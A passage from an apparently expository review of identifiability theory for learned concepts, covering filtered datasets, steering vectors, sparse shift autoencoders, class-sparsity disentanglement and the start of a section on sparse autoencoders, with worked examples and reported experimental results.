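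An unknown function $f$ generates each photograph $x = f(z)$ from a vector $z$ of $d_z$ hidden numbers. A concept is a linear map $A$ on this hidden space, and its value for a photograph is $Az$. The simplest concepts are called atoms. An atom is a vector $a$, and its value is a single number, the inner product $\langle a, z\rangle$. Redness could be one atom and size another. The concept "small and dark red" combines the two, so its map has two rows.

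To build a filtered dataset, somebody goes through the collection and keeps the photographs whose concept value seems to be $b$. This judgement is noisy, so photographs with nearby values also get in. The density of the hidden vectors in the filtered dataset is

$$p_C(z) \;\propto\; p(z)\prod_k q\big((Az-b)_k\big),$$

where $p$ is their density in the unfiltered collection, $q$ is the density of the noise, and $k$ runs over the rows of $A$. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, a photograph that misses the target value by 1 is 61% as likely to be kept as a perfect match, and one that misses it by 2 is 14% as likely.

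The density $p$ can have almost any form. If most of the red objects in the collection are tomatoes, the objects in the filtered dataset will also be rounder and shinier than those in the original. An intervention would avoid this by painting randomly chosen objects red, but filtering is much easier.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose a second model has its own function $\tilde f$, its own hidden space (possibly with a different number of dimensions), its own atoms and its own target values, and reproduces all the datasets exactly. The concepts are identifiable if, for every such model, we can match its atoms to the original ones so that every photograph satisfies

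$$\langle \tilde a_{\pi(i)}, \tilde f^{-1}(x)\rangle = \lambda_i\big(\langle a_i, f^{-1}(x)\rangle + w_i\big), \qquad \lambda_i \neq 0.$$

Here $\pi$ reorders the atoms, and $\lambda_i$ and $w_i$ are constants. The two models' concept values can therefore differ only in the order of the concepts and in the unit, sign and zero point of each, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. This is the "order and scale" rung of the ladder with a shift added, but the definition constrains only the chosen concepts, not the other hidden dimensions, and it leaves even the angles between the chosen concepts undetermined.

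Theorem 1 guarantees this for $n$ atoms, given the unfiltered dataset and $m$ filtered ones, under five assumptions:

1. The function $f$ is differentiable and never maps two hidden vectors to the same photograph.
2. The atoms are linearly independent. Each filtered dataset selects for one or more of them, and every atom has at least one dataset that selects for it.
3. The selection noise is Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere.
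4. Let $M$ be the matrix with a row for each filtered dataset and a column for each atom, containing $1/\sigma^2$ where the dataset selects for the atom and 0 elsewhere. Let $B$ be the same matrix with each nonzero entry multiplied by the target value. Then $M$ has rank $n$, and some vector $v$ satisfies $v^\top M = 0$ while every entry of $v^\top B$ is nonzero.
5. For any two atoms, some dataset selects for the first without the second, and some dataset does the reverse.

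Nobody has to tell the learner which datasets select for which atoms, or at what values, because the proof recovers this from the data.

### A worked example with two concepts

The proof compares each filtered dataset with the unfiltered one. Dividing one density by the other cancels $p(z)$, however complicated it is, along with the factor by which $f$ stretches the space. The log-odds can therefore be estimated from the photographs alone, for example by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. With $c_i = \langle a_i, z\rangle$ for the value of atom $i$, the log-odds for dataset $e$ are

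$$\log p(x) - \log p_e(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \Big(\tfrac12 M_{ei}\,c_i^2 - B_{ei}\,c_i\Big) + \text{constant}.$$

This is a quadratic function of the $n$ chosen concepts, and the other $d_z - n$ hidden dimensions have dropped out.

Take redness $r$ and size $s$, noise with variance 1, and three filtered datasets:

| Dataset | Selects for | Row of $M$ | Row of $B$ | Log-odds $L_e$, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
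| 1 | redness 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | ½(r − 2)² |
| 2 | size 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | ½(s − 1)² |
| 3 | redness 0 and size 3 | (1, 1) | (0, 3) | ½r² + ½(s − 3)² |

The vector $v = (1, 1, -1)$ cancels $M$, since adding the first two rows and subtracting the third gives (0, 0). The same operation on $B$ gives (2, −2), so the fourth assumption holds. Combining the log-odds in the same way removes the squares and leaves a linear function, $L_1 + L_2 - L_3 = 2s - 2r - 2$.

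Suppose a second model assigns the values $r'$ and $s'$ to a photograph and gives the same log-odds. From $L_1$, $r'$ must be either $r$ or $4 - r$, because both are equally far from 2. From $L_2$, $s'$ must be either $s$ or $2 - s$. The linear combination also requires $s' - r' = s - r$. Flipping only the redness satisfies this equation only if $r = 2$, flipping only the size requires $s = 1$, and flipping both requires $r - s = 1$. The second model must therefore agree with the first on all other photographs, and by continuity it must agree on these exceptions too.

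This calculation assumes that the second model has the same $M$ and $B$, which the full proof has to establish first. To do this, it finds the photographs where the log-odds are lowest, which are those that match a dataset's targets exactly. Matching dataset 1 fixes one hidden dimension and matching dataset 3 fixes two. Minimizing the sum $L_1 + L_3$ still fixes only two dimensions, so the concept behind dataset 1 must be one of the two behind dataset 3. Counting dimensions for every combination of datasets recovers $M$ up to the order of the concepts. The target values follow from how fast the log-odds rise. Among photographs of the same size, $L_3$ is lowest at redness 0 and higher by 2²/2 = 2 at the redness that dataset 1 selects for, so the two targets must be 2 apart.

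The third dataset needs new target values for both concepts. If it selected for redness 2 and size 1 again, $L_3$ would equal $L_1 + L_2$, and the data would only determine how far each photograph is from redness 2, not whether it is above or below. If there were also no photographs with redness close to 2, a second model could assign redness 3 to photographs with redness 1, use another hidden dimension to separate them from the photographs that really have redness 3, and still fit all the datasets. Without that gap, smoothness would rule out such folding, so the condition is stricter than necessary in some cases. Rajendran and colleagues expect that one fewer dataset could be enough under suitable assumptions, but they haven't proved it.

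### Why $n+2$ datasets are typically enough

A nonzero vector can multiply a matrix of rank $n$ from the left to give zero only if the matrix has at least $n + 1$ rows. Counting the unfiltered dataset, the method therefore needs at least $n + 2$ datasets. For five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional hidden space, one could use five datasets that each select for one concept, a sixth that selects for all five at new values, and the unfiltered dataset. The total is 7, compared with about 1,000 for methods that recover every hidden variable.

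Rajendran and colleagues also adapted Khemakhem and colleagues' proof to this setting, but that version needs $2n + 1$ datasets, or 11 for five concepts. Using fewer datasets depends on some of them selecting for several concepts at once. If every dataset selects for a single concept, $v$ can cancel $M$ only if datasets for the same concept offset each other. Each concept then needs two datasets with different target values, so the total is again $2n + 1$.

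However, the guarantee fails if the datasets always select for the same concepts together. If all three datasets in the example select for both redness and size, every row of $M$ is (1, 1), so the matrix has rank 1. The log-odds are then half the squared distance between the point $(r, s)$ and the dataset's target. Rotating all the points and targets by 45 degrees doesn't change these distances, so a model whose two "concepts" each mix redness with size fits the data perfectly. The same rotation prevented identification in the Gaussian model of brightness and size, and it can also let a classifier rely on the wrong one of two paired concepts.

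The data still determine something about the concepts in this case. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory on the same log-density ratios. In its main example, where these ratios are linear in the concepts, the paper shows that when the datasets vary too little, the part of the concept space along which they differ is still determined up to an affine map, while the rest can be scrambled arbitrarily. For redness and size, this result applies to comparisons between the filtered datasets. The squared terms cancel, so each comparison gives a linear function of $r$ and $s$. Three datasets whose targets don't lie on a line give two independent functions, so the two concepts can be recovered jointly, though not separately.

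Yi and colleagues also require every dataset to give a positive density to almost every combination of concept values, since otherwise the logarithms are undefined. A Gaussian filter meets this condition because it never excludes anything completely, but discarding every photograph that isn't red violates it.

### Simulations and CLIP

Rajendran and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with known concepts. They trained a network to distinguish each of $n + 1$ filtered datasets from the unfiltered one, and built its last layer in the quadratic form of the log-odds. With two to four concepts and three to eight hidden dimensions, the learned values explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the true ones ($R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.99). The mean correlation between each true concept and the matching learned coordinate was 0.86 to 0.98. The NeurIPS version adds larger hidden spaces, and these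 are the results when $f$ was nonlinear:

| Concepts | Hidden dimensions | $R^2$ | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The theorem requires no more datasets for 25 hidden dimensions than for 8, but it assumes the distributions are known exactly. The simulations had 5,000 samples per dataset, and recovery was clearly worse at 25 dimensions, which is still far fewer than 1,000. Rajendran and colleagues describe the simulated concepts as atomic. If this means each dataset selected for only one concept, then $n + 1$ filtered datasets were too few to satisfy the fourth assumption, and the good results in small spaces show that recovery can work without it.

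For images, Rajendran and colleagues used CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with their captions. A caption such as "a red flower" works rather like a filter, because the images that share it form a dataset selected for two concepts. The researchers passed computer-generated images of simple objects with six known properties through two pretrained CLIP models and used labels to fit a direction for each property. On held-out images, the average values along the shape direction in one model were 8.2 for cubes, 2.9 for cylinders, −3.6 for balls and −11.8 for ellipsoids, with standard deviations between 1.4 and 3.1. The two models' values for shape had a correlation of 0.95, close to the linear relationship that the theorem predicts.

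Other properties fitted less well. The correlation between the models was 0.53 for the object's scale and between 0.83 and 0.86 for the three colours. The value along the direction for the scene's orientation was high when the camera faced the scene directly and low when the scene was turned 30 degrees to either side (or the reverse, in the other model). It therefore measured how far the scene was turned, but not which way. Since the researchers used labels to find these directions, the experiment tests whether concepts are linear in CLIP, not whether filtered datasets alone would reveal them. The researchers say that their theory does not explain CLIP's behaviour, because CLIP's training objective differs from their setting.

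### From the theorem to foundation models

Linearity is a weak assumption in the theorem because $f$ can be almost any smooth one-to-one function, so we can usually choose hidden coordinates in which redness and size are straight axes. The assumption of Gaussian noise is more restrictive because it fixes the scale on which a concept is measured. For example, noise that is Gaussian in $r$ is not Gaussian in $r^3$. Rajendran and colleagues expect similar results for other kinds of noise but prove only the Gaussian case.

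Linearity becomes a strong assumption with a foundation model, because the coordinates are those the network learned. Rajendran and colleagues do not prove that pre-training produces coordinates in which a given concept is linear. For their language-model experiment, they assume, based on earlier experiments, that the model already represents truthfulness linearly. They also argue that large models' training data are diverse enough to essentially satisfy their core assumptions. But diversity is only one requirement. Web text is not sorted into datasets with Gaussian selection noise, and next-token prediction does not train a model to tell such datasets apart.

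*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* avoids the problem by not relying on linearity. Others have tried to derive linearity from next-token prediction. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) extends Liu and colleagues' approach from joint configurations to single concepts. In a simulation with five binary concepts, which have 32 joint configurations, a representation with 10 numbers was enough to classify all five concepts linearly. However, the method guarantees recovery only of linear mixtures of concepts, and the paper calls unique recovery of each concept "substantially challenging".

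The language-model experiment used LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, and TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of common misconceptions. An earlier method computed the average difference between the model's activations for true and false answers, then added this vector to the activations while the model was answering. The theory offers a possible explanation for why averaging helps. If the pairs differ consistently in truthfulness and randomly in other respects, the other differences cancel. Rajendran and colleagues changed the method to give more weight to training questions that resemble the current one, which amounts to multiplying by a "steering matrix".

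Accuracy was 25.7% for the unmodified model, 28.8% with the best earlier steering method and 29.5% with steering matrices. The language-modelling loss rose from 2.16 to 2.41 with the earlier method and 2.61 with steering matrices, so the gains in truthfulness came with worse ordinary predictions. The NeurIPS version reports an uncertainty of two percentage points for steering matrices, which is larger than their 0.7-point advantage over the earlier method.

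Even a large improvement would not have shown that the steering vector was the true direction for truthfulness. In the theory, a vector $\eta$ turns a false answer into a true one if $\langle a, \eta\rangle$ equals the difference between the two target values. This is one equation in thousands of unknowns, so a hyperplane of vectors satisfies it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make a similar argument about outputs in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They argue that adding any direction that later layers ignore to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same effect, at least for small changes.

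They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including truthfulness and politeness. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector changed the measured trait by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they count as negligible. They also compared two standard ways of extracting the vectors. In Llama, the two sentiment vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54), yet the outputs received similar sentiment scores. This may reflect weak steering rather than equivalence, because two vectors that barely affect the output would also give similar scores. Either way, it remains true in theory that changing a model's behaviour as intended does not identify the concept's direction.

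### Learning from pairs that differ in several unknown ways

With filtered datasets, someone still has to choose the concepts and do the filtering. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) instead use pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts, but not all. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in appeal, colour and texture, but both describe a round frame. The method subtracts one text's representation from the other's, which cancels every concept the two share, much as dividing densities cancels the unselected dimensions. It then encodes the difference as a short list of concept changes, from which a linear decoder reconstructs the difference.

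The guarantee again assumes that the model represents concepts linearly. The concepts that vary within pairs must also have linearly independent directions, so they can't outnumber the representation's dimensions. Their changes must span all possible directions of change. These conditions determine the changes up to an invertible linear map. But that isn't enough for steering, because each learned vector could still change every varying concept at once.

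Sparsity removes the remaining mixing. Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in language, a third only in grammatical gender, and a third in both. The true description uses (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 changes per pair on average. If we rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, almost every pair needs two changes. Joshi and colleagues prove that if the average number of changes may not exceed the true average, only the order and scale of the concepts remain undetermined. For every two concepts, their proof needs some pairs in which the first changes without the second, and some in which the second changes without the first. This is the fifth assumption of Rajendran and colleagues' theorem, with pairs in place of datasets.

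The proof also requires the sizes of the changes to vary continuously, but for many linguistic concepts they don't. If every change of language or gender has size 1 and the same sign, we can describe the pairs by "language minus gender" and "gender". Pairs that differ only in language then need one change, pairs that differ only in gender need two, and pairs that differ in both need one. The average is again 1.33, so we cannot use sparsity to distinguish this mixed description from the true one.

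Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The table gives the mean correlation between learned dimensions and concept labels, the best result for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and the result for a linear probe trained on the labels.

| Data | Shift autoencoder | Best ordinary autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
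| Two concepts, sometimes both at once | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage was by far the largest for correlated concepts in pairs where only one of them changed. It was much smaller when both concepts could change at once, which is the case the theory was designed for. For refusal, the advantage was within the margin of error, and the labelled probe did far better.

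Joshi and colleagues suggest that in practice one could pair texts drawn at random from a dataset. But two random sentences can differ in almost anything, so nearly all concepts would vary across the pairs, and they could easily outnumber the dimensions. The theory also requires the encoder to have exactly one dimension per varying concept. Nobody knows that number for ordinary text, so the experiments used as many dimensions as the representation itself. The method is designed to improve both concept recovery and steering, but when Joshi and colleagues increased the encoder's size beyond the number of varying concepts, the correlation with the true concepts fell substantially while steering became more accurate.

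## Can concepts be recovered without assuming that they are linear?

Filtered datasets can identify chosen concepts if the concepts are linear directions in the hidden space and the selection noise is Gaussian. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Yujia Zheng, Shaoan Xie and Kun Zhang, ICML 2025) drops both assumptions and relies on class labels. Sharks and turtles, for example, share some properties and differ in others, so comparing enough such classes might separate the properties.

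### Classes that affect different concepts

As before, an unknown smooth one-to-one function $f$ generates each photograph $x = f(z)$ from hidden concepts $z$. Some concepts, such as lighting, have the same distribution in every class. The others, $z_A$, depend on the class. A table $M$ of zeros and ones records which classes affect which concepts, and the concepts are independent of each other once the class is known:

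$$p(z_A \mid c) = \prod_i p(z_i \mid M_i \odot c).$$

Here $c$ lists the classes a photograph belongs to, and $M_i$ is the table's row for concept $i$. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so the zeros in $M_i$ remove the classes that don't influence the concept. The learner receives photographs and class labels, but not $M$.

A zero means that a class leaves a property at its default, which isn't quite the same as lacking the property. In the paper's example, "shark" affects predator, sleek body and ocean, while "turtle" affects ocean and shell. But knowing that an animal is a shark also tells us that it has no shell, so the zero for sharks and shells is correct only if having no shell is the default.

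### Why the sparsest structure separates concepts

Zheng, Xie and Zhang illustrate their theory with three concepts and four classes. The concepts are called A, B and C here:

| Concept | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This structure has seven links between classes and concepts. Suppose a second model replaces A with a mixture of A and C and changes its generator to compensate. Classes 1 and 4 affect A, and classes 1 and 3 affect C, so classes 1, 3 and 4 all affect the mixture, and the total rises to eight links. Mixing B into A instead would give nine. Every such replacement adds at least one link, so selecting the model with the fewest links among all those that fit the data would rule out these mixtures.

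This could fail if two effects cancel. If class 1 always raised A and C by the same amount, it would have no effect on the difference A − C, and a model with A − C in place of A would still have seven links. The theorems exclude this by requiring each class to affect its concepts in varying proportions. If class 1 changes A and C at rates (1, 2) in one photograph and (3, 4) in another, it affects every weighted sum of the two in at least one of them. A class that only shifts the averages of several concepts by fixed amounts violates this condition, so the theorems do not cover this case, which is perhaps the simplest way for classes to differ.

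The proof compares the true model with a second one that fits the data exactly. Because both generators are one-to-one, the learned concepts are a function of the true ones. Zheng, Xie and Zhang differentiate this function with respect to the class variables. They find that if a learned concept depends on some true concept, every class that affects the true concept must also affect the learned one. The learned structure therefore contains all the true links, after reordering. If it also has no more links than the true structure, the two must be the same:

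$$\hat M = PM,$$

where $P$ reorders the rows. This is their Proposition 2, which recovers the table of links even if some of the concepts stay mixed.

It also determines which mixtures are possible. Write $A_i$ for the set of concepts that class $i$ affects, and $A_i \setminus A_j$ for those that class $i$ affects and class $j$ does not. Theorem 1, on pairwise comparison, states that for any two classes

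$$\frac{\partial \hat z_{\pi(A_i \setminus A_j)}}{\partial z_{A_j}} = 0,$$

where $\pi$ matches the learned concepts to the true ones. The learned version of a concept that only class $i$ affects does not change with any of the concepts that class $j$ affects. For example, class 1 affects A and C, and class 3 affects B and C. Comparing them separates A from both B and C, and separates B from both A and C. Comparing classes 1 and 2 is less informative. It separates A and C from B, but A and C could still be mixed with each other.

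### When every concept can be separated

Theorem 2 recovers all the class-dependent concepts individually, under an assumption that Zheng, Xie and Zhang call structural diversity. For every concept, there must be a class that affects it, together with one or more other classes that do not affect it but between them affect all the other concepts. Put more simply, every other concept must appear in some class without this one. All three concepts in the example pass:

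- **A:** class 1 affects it, while class 3 affects B and C but not A.
- **B:** class 2 affects it, while class 1 affects A and C but not B.
- **C:** class 1 affects it, while class 4 affects A and B but not C.

The theorem then gives $\hat z_i = h_i(z_{\pi(i)})$ for every class-dependent concept, where each $h_i$ is one-to-one. This is the "order and a one-to-one recoding of each concept" rung of the ladder. If the class distributions also differ enough, the theorem guarantees that the class-independent concepts are recovered as a single block, with no class-dependent concept mixed in. Separating lighting from the other concepts in this block requires further conditions on which pixels each concept affects.

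If class 4 is deleted, concept A still passes because of class 3, and B still passes because of class 1. But C fails, because the only remaining class that doesn't affect C is class 2, which affects B and not A. Counting links explains the failure, since replacing C with a mixture of C and A leaves the structure's total at five. Class 1 is the only class that affects A, and it already affects C.

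Comparing classes 1 and 3 still recovers A and B individually. Comparing classes 2 and 3 shows that the learned C cannot depend on B, though it may depend on A as well as C. Zheng, Xie and Zhang regard such partial guarantees as the main practical advantage of their theory, because other theorems often guarantee nothing if an assumption fails for even one concept. The implications of the remaining mixing for shortcuts depend on the task, as a later section explains.

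In this example, C can still be recovered by using the assumption that concepts are independent within a class, which the proof of pairwise comparison does not use. Since the learned A is a recoding of A, this assumption requires the learned C to be independent of A. For any fixed value of A, the learned C must always rise or always fall as C increases, and its distribution must be the same for every value of A. The median of C must therefore always map to the median of the learned C, and likewise for every other percentile, so A cannot affect how C is recoded. Structural diversity is thus sufficient but not always necessary.

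The argument fails when exactly the same classes affect two concepts, because each learned concept could then depend on both true ones. If the two true concepts are Gaussian and have equal means and equal spreads within each class, rotating them changes neither the data nor the number of links.

Zheng, Xie and Zhang give dog breeds as an example of failure. If every breed is defined by shared features such as "barks" and "furry", each row of the table contains only ones, and adding more breeds would not help. If a cat class that affects "furry" and "meows" is added, "barks" and "meows" meet the condition, but "furry" still does not, since no class has barking without fur. Comparing dogs with cats therefore reveals the features that distinguish them but not the ones they share. In such cases the paper recommends falling back on older assumptions, such as linearity.

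The method can separate six concepts with only four classes if each concept depends on a different pair of classes. A common condition in earlier theorems would require 2 × 6 + 1 = 13 classes. The comparison is a little unfair because the proof differentiates with respect to class membership, which treats membership as continuous, whereas ordinary labels are binary.

### The same idea with actions, or without labels

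Two papers that predate the work on classes use sparsity in much the same way. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) considers hidden variables that change over time and depend on only a few observed actions or earlier variables. Its proof also first shows that the learned graph contains the true one, then uses sparsity to remove the extra links. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) extends this to any true graph with a partial guarantee, including a rule for which variables may stay mixed.

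*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) then removed the restriction to particular families of distributions. In its introductory example, a learner sees images of a tree, a robot and a ball, along with the robot's actions, and must recover the positions of all three. The paper proves separate theorems for continuous and discrete actions, with different conditions on how strongly the actions influence the hidden variables. The discrete version does not require derivatives with respect to on-or-off labels.

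*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the links between hidden variables and individual observed variables, such as pixels, and needs no labels or actions. In an image, for example, some hidden variables may affect only the left half, some only the right, and some both. These three groups do not mix with each other if the learned model has no more links than the true one and the links are visible in enough varied samples. Comparing more parts of the image divides the hidden variables into smaller groups, like the regions of a Venn diagram, but variables within a group can stay mixed.

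This approach would be attractive for foundation models because nobody has to supply classes, but it requires different parts of the data to depend on different concepts. If every number in a representation depends on every concept, the Venn diagram has only one region and the theorem doesn't separate any of the concepts.

### What else the theorems assume

The assumption that the generator is one-to-one is a strong one. If a bush hides an animal's tail, photographs of long-tailed and short-tailed animals can be identical, and no method can recover the tail's length from them. Zheng, Xie and Zhang also require smooth, positive densities on connected domains, which suits quantities such as size but not yes-or-no concepts. Many of their illustrations, including "barks" and "shell", are naturally yes-or-no, as are the red light and the pedestrian in the self-driving car example.

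The paper justifies independence within a class with the example of wings and feathers, which are related in general but become independent once we know that the animal is a bird. This works because nearly all birds have both. The assumption is less convincing for properties that vary within a class. For example, heavier dogs also tend to have longer legs. The proof of pairwise comparison doesn't use the independence assumption, but the proof of Theorem 2 uses it to keep the class-independent concepts out of the class-dependent ones.

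Sparsity is easier to defend, because the theorems only require the learned structure to have no more links than the true one. The true structure can therefore be fairly dense (seven of the twelve entries in the example are ones). A model with the fewest links among all models that fit perfectly will meet this requirement. Finding that model is harder, because the number of links gives a training algorithm no gradient. The experiments therefore penalise the sum of the links' absolute sizes instead. A model can reduce this penalty by weakening a link rather than removing it, and the theorems do not cover this substitution.

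Finally, the paper assumes that the learned model exactly reproduces the distribution of photographs in every class. It gives no bound on how far the concepts can deviate if the fit is good but not exact. By contrast, Nelson and colleagues' results for middle layers allow a tolerance.

### Simulations and five image datasets

In the simulations, Zheng, Xie and Zhang drew class-dependent concepts from Gaussians with mean zero and varying spread, and mixed them with an invertible neural network. They then fitted a model of the same kind to 10,000 samples and repeated each experiment ten times. When the data had structural diversity, the correlations between true and learned concepts were higher and the results varied less between runs. Without the structural conditions, the method failed to recover most concepts. This supports the theory, but they chose the strength of the sparsity penalty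 by checking which value best recovered the true concepts, which would be impossible with real photographs.

For the image datasets, they changed one learned concept at a time and looked at how the generated picture changed. They highlighted the concepts that varied most and named them by eye:

| Dataset | What changed in the pictures |
|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Pullovers: sleeve length, torso length, shoulder width. Boots: heel height, ankle width, toe width |
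| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | Angle, height, thickness |
| AnimalFace | Pandas: bear-like appearance, black-and-white colouring |
| Flower102 | Blooming, across different angles and surroundings |
| FFHQ (70,000 human faces) | Several features at once for age, for makeup and for gender |

The clothing concepts look sensible, and they persisted when the researchers added noise to the images. But the datasets don't include true values for sleeve length or shoulder width, so the pictures cannot show whether the learned coordinate for sleeves also responds to something less visible. It's also unclear whether these datasets satisfy structural diversity, because their true table of classes and concepts is unknown.

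In the face images, by contrast, changing the "age" coordinate altered skin, eyes and face shape together, and changing "makeup" altered lipstick, eye shadow and powder. Zheng, Xie and Zhang consider this consistent with pairwise comparison, which allows concepts to stay mixed when the same classes affect them. Their explanation is reasonable, but a method with no guarantees could easily produce the same pictures.

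A supplementary evaluation adds photographs of birds and other animals and reports two scores for separation. The mutual information gap, which measures how much more the best coordinate reveals about a concept than the second-best does, is 8.135. The score for whether each coordinate represents a single concept is 16.533. The paper describes the results as "strong disentanglement", but both scores normally run from 0 to 1, so these figures are presumably percentages, and 8% and 17% would be rather weak.

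In these experiments, the researchers trained small generative models on 12 processor cores. They didn't use any foundation models, which they list as future work. One could treat a foundation model's representation as the observed data $x$ and fit a second model to it, using class labels for the inputs. The guarantee would then require the representation to preserve every concept, but the last layer of a language model need not preserve anything that doesn't affect its predictions. Even if the guarantee held, it would apply to the second model's concepts, not to the foundation model's own coordinates.

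### Predicting what happens at unseen attributes

The theorems so far concern classes that appear in the training data. Yi and colleagues, whose framework showed what can still be recovered when filtered datasets vary too little, also ask when a model gives the right distribution for a class or condition it has never seen. In a concept modulation model, an observed attribute $a$ (such as a class, an environment or a drug treatment) selects a setting, which determines the distribution of the concepts $c$. The concepts then generate the data $x$. Competing models share the rule that turns settings into distributions, but can differ in which setting an attribute selects and in how concepts generate data.

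Their first theorem says that if two models agree on the data for every observed attribute, a single one-to-one map $\tau$ of the concept space connects them. The same map has to work for all the observed attributes. Finding out how well the data identify the concepts then means finding out which maps the assumptions still allow. The extrapolation theorem uses the log-density ratio between an attribute and a reference attribute $a_0$ from the training data:

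$$\Delta_a(c) = \log p(c \mid a) - \log p(c \mid a_0).$$

The two models agree at an unseen attribute $a$ if and only if

$$\Delta'_a(c) = \Delta_a(\tau(c))$$

for almost every $c$, where the prime marks the second model. Both theorems assume that the generator is one-to-one, possibly followed by noise that never makes two different distributions look the same. The requirement of positive densities, which already ruled out hard filters, also excludes an intervention that sets a concept to one fixed value.

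This condition does not hold automatically. Yi and colleagues give a counterexample in which each attribute tilts the distribution of the concepts in a direction that can be set freely for that attribute. Even when the observed attributes are diverse enough to identify the concepts up to an affine map, a second model can match the first on all of them and have a completely different direction for an unseen attribute. Identifying the concepts is therefore not enough to predict how a new attribute will affect them.

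Extrapolation requires a rule that connects new attributes to old ones. Suppose a biologist has measured untreated cells, cells with drug 1 and cells with drug 2, and wants to predict the effect of both drugs together. One such rule is that the log-density ratio for both drugs, relative to untreated cells, is the sum of the separate ratios, up to a constant. Under this rule, if each drug only shifts the mean of a Gaussian concept with variance 1, drug 1 by 1 and drug 2 by 2, then both together shift it by 3. All models that satisfy the rule and fit the three observed conditions give the same prediction for the fourth.

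If the drugs can interact, the biologist has to measure the combination itself as well as the other three conditions. A corollary extends this to many attributes. With ten drugs and interactions between at most two at a time, 56 conditions (the untreated cells, the 10 single drugs and the 45 pairs) determine the data distribution for all 1,024 combinations. But if three of the drugs have a joint effect that no pair reveals, the models will still make the same predictions, and those predictions will be wrong.

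This kind of extrapolation doesn't require the concepts to be identified. In the drug example, the treatments might affect only one direction in a concept space with many dimensions. The models would then make the same prediction for the combined treatment even if some of the remaining concepts stayed thoroughly mixed. So correct predictions about new combinations don't show that a model has separated the concepts a person would name, and a model that has separated them may still be unable to predict a new attribute.

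Yi and colleagues support the framework with mathematical proofs. They also show that their log-density ratios recover known results on nonlinear ICA, causal representation learning and drug or gene perturbations, though they rely on the original papers for the last step of each identifiability proof. They report no experiments, so nobody has yet tested whether the additive rule holds for the concepts in a foundation model. They suggest applying the framework in future to systems that learn concepts from indirect supervision, such as labels and logical constraints, where reasoning shortcuts arise.

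## Do sparse autoencoders and similar methods find the true concepts?

Filtered datasets, text pairs and class labels all give the learner information about how the concepts vary. Researchers who want to understand a finished foundation model often have only its representations, so they try to extract the concepts from those. *When Are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann et al., 2023) examines when such extracted concepts are unique. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are widely used for this extraction. People use SAE features to steer models, remove knowledge from them and monitor them, which can go wrong if the features don't represent the concepts they appear to.

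### How a sparse autoencoder works

To train an SAE, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the representation $r$ at one layer. An encoder $h$ turns $r$ into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. A decoder then multiplies this list by a matrix $G$ to rebuild $r$. The standard training objective is to minimise

$$\mathbb E\big[\,\|r - G\,h(r)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|h(r)\|_1\big], \qquad h(r) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wr + b).$$

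ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The penalty $\|h(r)\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the list, so it favours using few features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to accurate reconstruction. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest numbers.

Each column of $G$ is a feature's direction in the representation space, and the matching entry of $h(r)$ measures how active the feature is. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. For Pythia-160M, whose representations have 768 numbers, an SAE might have 4,096 features with 40 active at a time. The extra features reflect the superposition hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works only if few concepts are active at once.

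Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat extraction as identifying a generative model. Concepts $c$ come from an unknown distribution $Q$, and an unknown mixing rule $K$ turns them into representations. Suppose that $r$ equals $Gc$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and that each concept independently has a density proportional to $e^{-\alpha|c_i|}$. The log-probability of the concept values given $r$ is then, up to a constant,

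$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|r - Gc\|^2 - \alpha\|c\|_1.$$

Maximising this is the same as minimising the SAE objective with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\alpha$, so the encoder quickly approximates the most probable concept values under this model. Whether those values are the true ones depends on whether a different $Q$ and $K$ could produce the same representations.

### A guarantee as the intersection of two sets

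Suppose two models, $(Q, K)$ and $(Q', K')$, satisfy the same assumptions and produce the same distribution of representations. Under two technical conditions, Squires and Ravikumar prove that a one-to-one map $\tau$ connects their concepts. This map has to pass two tests:

- Applying $\tau$ to concepts drawn from $Q$ must give a distribution that the assumptions allow. Call the set of such maps $\mathcal T_Q$.
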